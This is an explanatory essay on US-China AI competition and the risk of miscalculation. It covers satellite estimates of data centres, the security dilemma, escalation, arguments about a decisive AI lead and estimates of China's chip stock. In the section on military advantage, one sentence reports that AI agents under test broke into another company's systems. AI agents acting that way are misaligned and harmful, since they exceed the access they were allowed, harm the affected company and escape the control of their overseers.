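# AI competition between states and the risk of miscalculation

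## The problem and its basic terms

AI competition between states is the effort of governments, above all those of the United States and China, to have more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies do most of the building, and the same machines can serve a shopping site or an air force, so a government has trouble telling how strong a rival is becoming and for what purpose. The risk of miscalculation is that a government will judge this wrongly and race against an opponent who was not racing or, at the extreme, attack a site that posed no threat.

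### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

In October 2023, builders began clearing land near Hohhot, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, for a data centre whose AI chips belong to Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company. Three of its buildings were running by August 2026, according to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the public database of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that they hold the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for comparing stocks of different chips), draw 170 megawatts for computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. It projects a draw of 351 megawatts by early 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

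Analysts infer much of this from what is visible outside the buildings. Epoch concluded that the first building was running because it looked complete and because some of the fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in a satellite image, as moving objects do. Nine months later, water vapour above the towers suggested that it was still running. The evidence for another building included cars parked out front. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about such signs. It says that parked vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and that no optical satellite can see the chips indoors.

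Epoch AI names Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger but lists no user. For a similar site in Hebei province, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists the user as "Alibaba (likely)", which is an inference. An analyst in Washington cannot tell from the pictures whether the machines train chatbots, design weapons or do both. A government also has intercepts and informants, which may provide some of the missing information.

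A site's location does not show whether its purpose is commercial or military either. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, where Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have built computing infrastructure. A manager at Alibaba Cloud gives cheap green power as a leading attraction. This is an ordinary commercial reason to build there, but a weapons laboratory would also benefit from cheap power.

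It is also unclear whether a data centre complex planned in western China would serve commercial or military purposes. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips subject to American export restrictions, with about 70% of the capacity in a single government-backed complex. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* says the complex could train commercial language models like DeepSeek's, but also that Washington would worry about a military edge. One of the projects named Infinigence AI as a customer, but that firm wants to supply computing power to others as a utility supplies electricity, so the end users remain unknown.

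### How a model is made, as far as an outsider can follow

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer needs compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models) and a very large body of data, mostly text, images and computer code. In training, chips process the data repeatedly and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the field's dominant method as turning ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance. Governments therefore track how many chips and how much electric power are available.

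Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, after the main training run, that fits the model to particular tasks. One developer might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations, and a defence ministry might fine-tune the same model on intelligence reports. Deployment means running copies of the finished model for the public or within an organisation. A single data centre can be used for experiments, training and deployment, as Epoch AI notes in its definition of the term, but a developer can also train a model in one place and run it in another.

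Some of these stages are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Large stocks of compute are hard to hide because they need buildings, substations and cooling. Data and fine-tuning leave few outward traces, even though they do much to adapt a general model for military use. Deployment is visible when the product is public, but mostly hidden when the customer is an army. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run and test it. Rivals can use it to assess its maker's abilities unusually well, but it doesn't show them the fine-tuned copies that others have made from it.

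### Dual use, private information and the security dilemma

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that scholars and political actors increasingly treat AI as dual use. Calling the chips at Horinger dual use means only that an army could use them, which is true of almost any large computer. It does not show that an army is using them.

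Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. If the Chinese government knows who rents the chips at Horinger, for example, that is private information. Announcing it may not help, because the rival has reason to doubt the announcement. Even companies with no war in view can overstate their progress. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month in the Federation of American Scientists' study shows unfinished foundations. The study notes that the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the bargaining model of war, private information and the incentive to misrepresent it are among the reasons states fail to settle disputes peacefully.

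However, a rival would also like to know things about AI that nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong things. A government may be unsure what its own best model could do in a war. Candour would remove the ignorance caused by secrecy but not this uncertainty, so each side could still read the balance of power in its own favour.

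A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose that China wants Horinger because foreign export controls cannot cut off chips that Huawei designs itself. The United States sees more computing power of unknown purpose. If it responds with larger data centres or tighter controls, China has a stronger reason to build, and the cycle can continue even if neither state intends aggression. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

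Beijing also has reason to worry. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch tracks is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which has about six times Horinger's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how foreign governments might regard American companies that openly aim to build systems better than humans at most cognitive tasks. Some might fear that the United States would use a lead in such systems to destroy their sovereignty, and might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The paper calls these capabilities speculative, but a government can act on its fear of them even if they are never developed.

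### Miscalculation, accident and inadvertent escalation

*AI and International Security*, a report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses "miscalculation" for decisions based on incorrect interpretations of an adversary's behaviour or of the operational context. A slightly stricter definition is more useful to an analyst. A miscalculation is a decision that a state would not have taken had it judged capabilities, intentions or consequences correctly. A false belief is therefore not enough. If the United States wrongly believed that Horinger served the Chinese army, but would have imposed the same sanctions had it known the truth, it was mistaken but did not miscalculate. A miscalculation also does not require carelessness, since a good analyst can reason well from poor evidence and still be wrong.

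RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. States often escalate on purpose, but they can also escalate by two other routes that are easy to confuse with miscalculation. The data centre can illustrate all three routes.

- **Miscalculation:** a state sabotages the site because it believes that the machines design weapons, when in fact they answer shoppers' questions.
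- **Accident:** a state's spies break into the site's network only to look around, and a fault in their software shuts down the regional power grid. Nobody ordered the damage. RAND's own examples are crews who bomb the wrong target or stray across a border.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state deliberately disables the cooling system and regards this as a mild act, well short of war. The rival runs part of its air defence from the same building and takes the sabotage for the opening of an attack. The act was deliberate, but its author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory.

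The categories overlap, because a state that escalates inadvertently has usually misjudged the consequences of its act, but they are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. RAND recommends rules of engagement, training and firm command to guard against accidents. To guard against inadvertent escalation, it recommends that each side make its thresholds known, as the United States did when it warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the first Gulf War. That work has hardly begun for AI, if *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is right that states' red lines are unclear and will depend on how far their armed forces rely on AI. Many miscalculations never lead to fighting, as when a government spends heavily to stay ahead of a rival that was not trying to compete.

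### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. *The War of Fog*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial from the George W. Bush administration, uses two common examples, calling Israel's 1967 attack on the Arab forces assembled against it pre-emptive and Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor preventive. According to the editorial, officials in that administration saw little difference between the two kinds of attack.

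A half-built data centre poses no imminent threat of attack, so an attack on Horinger would almost always be preventive, based on a forecast of what the machines might make possible years later. It could count as pre-emptive only in a crisis, if the rival's forces depended on the site and were already preparing to move. Both terms describe what the attacker believes, and either kind of attack can be a miscalculation.

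### Three uncertainties

The statement that a state is "uncertain about its rival's AI" can mean at least three things.

A state may not know how capable a rival's AI is. The Horinger data center and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei have almost the same power for computing equipment, 170 and 169 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and Zhangbei 32,000, largely because Epoch believes Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend processors and Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20. An analyst who guessed the wrong chip would misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Horinger has about 18% of the power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee but, by Epoch's estimate, 7% of its computing capacity. These figures describe hardware and don't show how good a model the owner can make with it.

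A state may not know what a rival's AI is for. Neither perfect knowledge of the rival's chips nor a complete test of a published model would answer that question.

A state may also not know what its rival intends. Suppose a defector proves that the Chinese army rents a third of the machines at Horinger. The army might want them to detect incoming missiles, manage its supplies or plan an invasion of Taiwan, and its leaders might not have decided yet. Intentions can also change faster than physical facilities. Cautious planners therefore have reason to watch a rival's capability whatever its present aims, but they are not justified in inferring those aims from the capability.

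That last inference is the most common way analysts confuse the three. An analyst sees a large site, assumes that anything so large must have a military purpose, and treats that purpose as evidence of a plan to attack. Each step needs its own evidence. Inferring from a peaceful reputation that a capability is harmless is just as faulty.

### The order of judgements

An analyst who wants to keep these questions apart can take them in sequence.

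1. **What does AI add to national power?** AI is widely regarded as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads across most of an economy and keeps improving. Its value to a state then depends on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.
2. **How capable is the rival's AI?** Analysts often express the answer as a capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's on a stated test.
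3. **What are the systems for?** This turns on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on several attributes of the technology.
4. **What does the rival intend, and is racing a sensible reply?** Part of the answer lies in what models of technology races call decisiveness: how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.
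5. **Could the remaining uncertainty lead to attack or escalation?** Here the analyst has to consider, among other things, whether the rival has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.
6. **What would reduce the uncertainty?** The options include inspection, disclosure and confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or rules of conduct that prevent misunderstanding without limiting arms.

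The order matters because an error at one step carries into the steps after it. An analyst who overrates AI's military value at the first step will find Horinger alarming however large or small it is.

At the fifth step, uncertainty can make war more or less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how two sides that measure the balance differently might go to war, each expecting to win. But uncertainty can also hold a state back, since a government that does not know which sites matter, or whether destroying them would end the rival's programme, has a poor case for attacking. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, making a preventive war over it less likely. Puscas notes that under high tension, human decision-makers have more often than not looked for a way out, and that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation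 have been relatively rare.

That record is only partly reassuring, because it comes from crises in which people made decisions at human speed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races are associated with a markedly higher probability of war when they occur within an existing rivalry, as the competition between the United States and China does. This is a correlation, and rivals may arm because they already expect to fight. To show that uncertainty itself pushed a state towards war, an analyst needs evidence that its leaders were uncertain or mistaken at the time and would have held back had they known better.

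## Why states treat AI capability as a measure of power

Governments have at least four reasons for wanting to lead in AI. It could speed up their economic growth, strengthen their armed forces or raise their standing in the world. It could also give an irreversible lead to the first country to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. A government's judgement of a rival depends heavily on which of these reasons it has in mind. Having models half a year behind a rival's would matter little if AI is important mainly for economic growth, but could be decisive if the first country to build such a system gains a permanent lead.

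### What leaders have said and planned

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He did not explain how leadership in AI would bring such power. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, opens with the remark.

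China's State Council had issued a national AI plan two months earlier. The plan described AI as a "major strategic opportunity", proposed to "build China's first mover advantage" and aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Later Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, China publicly emphasises integrating AI across its economy over frontier research. But the newspaper also reports that American officials have found evidence of Chinese-linked entities trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, so China's policy may go beyond what it emphasises publicly.

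American officials talk more openly of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people across cognitive tasks. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But the plan also aims to speed up the adoption of AI in industry and the armed forces, which brings it closer to China's emphasis on using AI than its title suggests.

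In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump wrote on social media: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. Like Putin, he did not say what the winner would gain. The posts attacked domestic opponents of AI and data centres, whom Trump accused of a conspiracy that pleased only China, and he had an obvious political reason to describe the stakes as high. Budgets and regulations are better evidence of what a government believes, because it has to give something up to adopt them.

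### Growth through a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology adds to national power indirectly. Firms adopt it and become more productive, the economy grows, and the government can afford more soldiers, weapons and influence abroad. Hickey (2024) describes this process for large AI models in *The GPT Dilemma*, and also includes gains in trade and scientific research. Horowitz argues that no country keeps its military superiority for long without the economy to support it, and cites the decline of the Ottoman Empire and imperial China.

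Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. In his account, power shifted when one economy spread such a technology through its many industries faster than any other. Many historians had instead explained the rise of great powers by their hold on "leading sectors", new industries such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution or chemicals in the Second, which let them collect the profits before others caught up.

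In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. His twentieth-century example is Japan, whose firms took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms used computers more widely.

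If AI follows this pattern, a country needs many people who can adapt models for uses such as hospital records or parts warehouses, but it does not need the world's best laboratory. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argued in a 2023 paper that China is much worse at diffusion than people commonly assume.

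Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and other things also changed during each of them. AI may also spread differently from electricity. Factories had to rebuild their floors around electric motors, which took decades, while a firm can rent an AI model over the internet in an afternoon, but reorganising the firm's work around the model may take as long as rebuilding the factory floors did. Ding's assessment of China also predates the AI Plus guidelines, in which the Chinese government made diffusion a national target. His history is a good reason to doubt that inventing AI first is enough, but analysts can't use it to predict which country will use AI better in 2030.

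### Military advantage

AI could also strengthen armed forces directly. Horowitz compares it to the internal combustion engine or electricity, which made many weapons possible without being weapons themselves. He writes that AI can direct vehicles and aircraft without human supervision, interpret information, and help commanders coordinate a battle. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video, used AI to identify objects in images, as photo-tagging software does. In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), Horowitz and his co-authors also compared AI to electricity and observed that past industrial revolutions had changed the balance of power.

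This means a better model does not by itself make a better army. Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Even after everyone understood the idea, it was hard to copy, and the Soviet Union failed after decades of trying.

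Horowitz developed adoption capacity theory from such cases. It predicts how quickly a military innovation will spread, based on its cost and the organisational change it demands. Cost depends on the hardware and on whether civilian firms are already paying for development. Organisational change is harder when an innovation threatens the people who run the service. An air force led by fighter pilots can accept software that sorts drone footage, because it takes nobody's high-status job. The same air force may resist swarms of cheap drones that would replace fighters. Horowitz notes that the American military failed to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously.

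How long a military lead in AI would last therefore depends on where the useful applications come from. If they closely resemble commercial products, Horowitz expects them to spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and the first country to use them will not stay ahead for long. If they come from secret defence research, as stealth aircraft did, or if training them costs more than most countries can pay, he expects the leader to keep its advantage for longer. He does not claim to know which will happen.

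Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one constrained task, but the frontier models of 2026 do many kinds of work. Hickey points out that such models cost little to move from one field to another. Computer hacking fits the comparison with electricity least well. In July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, 700 AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent that can do this is close to being a weapon in itself, and a state could use it without building an aircraft or retraining a pilot.

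Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, concedes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that procurement rules and risk aversion may slow the military use of AI. But he expects competition between states to make delay intolerable. This is plausible for software, which an armed force can install without waiting for a shipyard, but doubtful as a general rule. The Soviet navy faced fierce competition throughout the Cold War and still did not master aircraft carriers.

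### A decisive lead

Some writers argue that AI could make the usual delays irrelevant. They believe the first country to control AGI, or a still more capable superintelligence, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of all other countries.

1. A developer builds AI that can do much of the work of AI research.
2. The AI helps to build a better successor, which speeds up the next round of research. This feedback is known as an intelligence explosion.
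3. The leader's advantage grows because it enters the fast phase first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.
4. The leader uses its AI to automate industry and invent weapons.
5. Rivals cannot copy the AI, stop it or defend themselves in time.

Some evidence supports the beginning of this sequence. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are starting to use their most sophisticated models to train the next generation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. However, these respondents were not experts on factories or armed forces, which the later steps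 depend on.

The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre are among those who doubt that ideas can turn into power so quickly. A state with a brilliant design for a missile interceptor still has to procure and produce it, and crews have to learn to use it. Believers in a decisive lead reply that AI would automate production as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which collects several versions of this argument, suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But someone would have to build the first of these factories with existing machines, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

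Espionage could also shrink the lead. A trained model is a set of files, which are easier to copy than a shipyard. Brundage cites reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. When he wrote in 2025, Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state, and a foreign intelligence service would be harder to stop. But theft would not make the two sides equal, because the thief also needs enough computing power to run the model, and a stolen copy is soon out of date if the leader's AI is improving every week.

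The most important objection concerns nuclear weapons, since a country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Other writers worry that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, whose argument is supported by decades of nuclear strategy, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The case against him depends on machines that nobody has built. Rendall and colleagues think the question may be beyond human judgement, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

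Even a very capable AI might not give its first developer a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman observe that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country leading its development would not necessarily gain such an advantage. They also note that an advantage is always relative, and that rivals could use coercion or force to stop the leader before its advantage became decisive.

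A decisive lead therefore requires every step to work, and to do so faster than several kinds of resistance. The evidence so far supports only the first step and perhaps the start of the second. But a government may be unwilling to bet its survival on the later steps failing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats it as possible that superintelligence would bring a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a stark version of the fear of lost sovereignty, the premise that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect the Communist Party to lose power or the country to stop being a great power.

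### Prestige

States may also want to lead in AI for the prestige. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the contest for AI leadership reminded many people of the space race, in which landing men on the Moon brought the United States far more admiration than military power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Many people changed their minds that week about which country was ahead, although neither country had gained a weapon or a factory.

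A government that wanted AI mainly for prestige would pay for public firsts and high test scores even if few of its citizens used the result, and it would have little reason to keep its best work secret. Trump's boast about leading China fits this motive, but a president who cared only about growth or defence might say the same. The evidence that prestige is a separate motive is therefore weak. Prestige may still reinforce the other motives, since a country with a reputation for the best AI can attract researchers, customers and allies.

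### A lead on tests beside the use of AI

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index, which combines many capability tests. The gap may have grown since then, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times in September that China appeared to be falling behind its American competitors.

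The figures on use do not show a similar American lead. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36.5% of the population. These figures are not directly comparable because they are a year apart and the American one counts firms while the Chinese one counts people. The Chinese figure also includes uses that add little to industry, such as a student asking a chatbot for help with an essay. The American figure gives the same weight to a firm that drafts its emails with AI as to one that has automated its warehouse.

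Suppose comparable figures did exist, and showed that 22% of firms used AI in country A and 30% in country B. Suppose also that the two countries have the same number of firms, all of the same size, and that firms in country A use the latest models while those in country B use models that are seven months older. Country B would have 30 firms using AI for every 22 in country A, so country A would gain more only if seven months of progress made a model at least 36% more useful to an ordinary firm.

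If only 24% of firms in country B used AI, a 9% improvement would be enough to put country A ahead. The result also depends on the kind of work. An older model may be almost as good as a new one for summarising documents, which would put *v* close to 1, but *v* may be much lower for writing software. The Los Angeles Times dates a major leap to January 2026, when models started to master coding and could act as agents. A firm may get very little from a model that predates such a leap.

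The calculation assumes that benefits add up firm by firm, as in Ding's argument. It does not apply to an AI that finds a way into an enemy's air-defence network, because one copy in one building might be enough. Neither real figure measures how much the two armed forces use AI. A lead of seven months is therefore evidence of an advantage in research. To judge power from that lead, an analyst needs to know who is using the models, what they are using them for, and whether a slightly better model makes much difference to that use.

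### Is the race a story told by firms and officials?

Some critics think governments have accepted the idea of an AI race too easily. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, titled a chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has described the American effort to win as a "costly illusion of control". During Trump's first presidency, Hass and Balin observed in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* that both governments' public statements and national plans were reinforcing a zero-sum view of the competition.

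The critics can point to people who benefit from the story. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's prospects against China. At a forum in September 2026, someone asked Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, how the company would approach federal regulation if Democrats won control of Congress. She turned to the need to stay ahead of China: "You cannot do safety from second place." Companies also publish analysis for the governments they hope to influence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that shares its title with Puscas's United Nations report, predicts that AI will reshape the balance of power. It draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, so it is useful evidence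 of what such people believe, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Chinese diplomats also benefit from their account of AI, because stressing its everyday use lets them argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the company or government making it. The attempts to copy American models that US officials describe would be real competition regardless of what anyone called them, and the Chinese government was writing about first-mover advantage in 2017, before most people had heard of OpenAI.

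Much of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. Growth and military strength have no finish line short of a decisive lead, and a country that falls behind in either may catch up later. The critics therefore have good reason to object when officials cite growth or jobs as proof that second place means ruin. Their case is weaker if they conclude that nothing serious is at stake, since a lasting advantage in productivity or military software would matter even if it didn't end the competition. Whether China is racing to superintelligence is a separate question about its intentions, which American speeches about winning may influence.

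## Estimating a rival's AI capability from outside

Analysts usually judge a rival's AI by both the chips that go into it and the models that come out, combining observation with guesswork at every step. They count the rival's chips, estimate how much computing power went into particular models, and test the models that outsiders can obtain. They then make an allowance for models that the rival has kept back.

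### Counting the chips

Analysts convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. China's stock consists of chips bought legally from abroad, chips made by Chinese companies, and smuggled chips. The first two rows of the table come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the third comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

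| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, stated chip performance |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | Indictments, press investigations, a guessed detection rate |
| All chips in China | about 2.0 million | 1.2–3.3 million (ends added up) | |

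The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD have to report their sales to investors. Almost half of the total comes from about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules.

An analyst estimates China's production of AI computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each, and both are uncertain. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and, based on their specifications, rates each at about 77% of an H100, for a total of 499,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's researchers put the same chip at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which would reduce the total to 390,000. The difference is larger than ChinaTalk's estimate for Alibaba's and Baidu's chips combined. Estimates of the number of chips have also changed. CFR treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as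 a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI now estimates that many in a study of Huawei's plans. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia should produce about 25 times as much computing power that year.

Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left the legal supply chain or went missing, and two cases make up almost nine-tenths of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been tried in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

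To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share is detected. It considered detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Epoch AI also worked from the buyers' end, multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handles. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, against 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two results are encouragingly close, but the assumed volume per dealer ranged from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. A single news story can also change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

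The central estimates add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The table's range of 1.2 to 3.3 million comes from adding up all the low ends and all the high ends. That range is probably too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all three estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 1.5 to 3 million. Nearly all the uncertainty above the central figure comes from smuggling.

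Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this the most uncertain part of its count. It asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. With rented chips and a lower figure for smuggling, it estimates a total of 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world's stock. The rented share may now shrink. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

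Even the figure for legal imports depends on whether an analyst counts chips held in Hong Kong. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage there in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so counting these chips would more than double the figure. If Beijing approved the imports, the chips could cross the border within days.

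In a companion article from ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino checked the total by a different method, estimating how much computing power China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance cameras and training runs would need. He had not seen the first result, and he also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the workloads he listed required only about 558,000, and he reached the larger number by assuming that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are busy at any moment. At 30% his total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

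A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips if the officials were counting 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they were counting 16-bit ones.

A single total also hides differences in what chips can do. The H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, but it has so much memory bandwidth that it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. Huawei's chips, by contrast, are less useful than their specifications suggest because their software is immature. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia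 until November 2026, has argued that China can simply use more chips to make up for weaker ones. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Huawei does connect far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, but it hasn't published the measurements that would show how well its largest systems work.

### Estimating the compute behind one model

A country's total computing power limits how many models it can train and how many people can use them, but it is a poor guide to any single model. To estimate the computation used to train one model, analysts use the rule of thumb that each token of training data takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

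DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how the calculation works. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If each chip achieved 35% of that speed, it did about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and training took about 110,000 chip-days. Finishing in 57 days would require about 1,930 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it had used.

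The close match shows that DeepSeek's account is internally consistent. An outsider who downloads the model can count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used. The 35% is an assumption, and the 57 days are calculated from the hours DeepSeek reported.

When a developer discloses less, the uncertainties multiply. Suppose an analyst believes that a rival ran between 2,000 and 4,000 chips for 45 to 90 days at 20% to 40% of their peak speed. Each of these ranges spans a factor of two, but the resulting estimate of total computation spans a factor of eight, from 18,000 to 144,000 days of work by one chip at peak speed.

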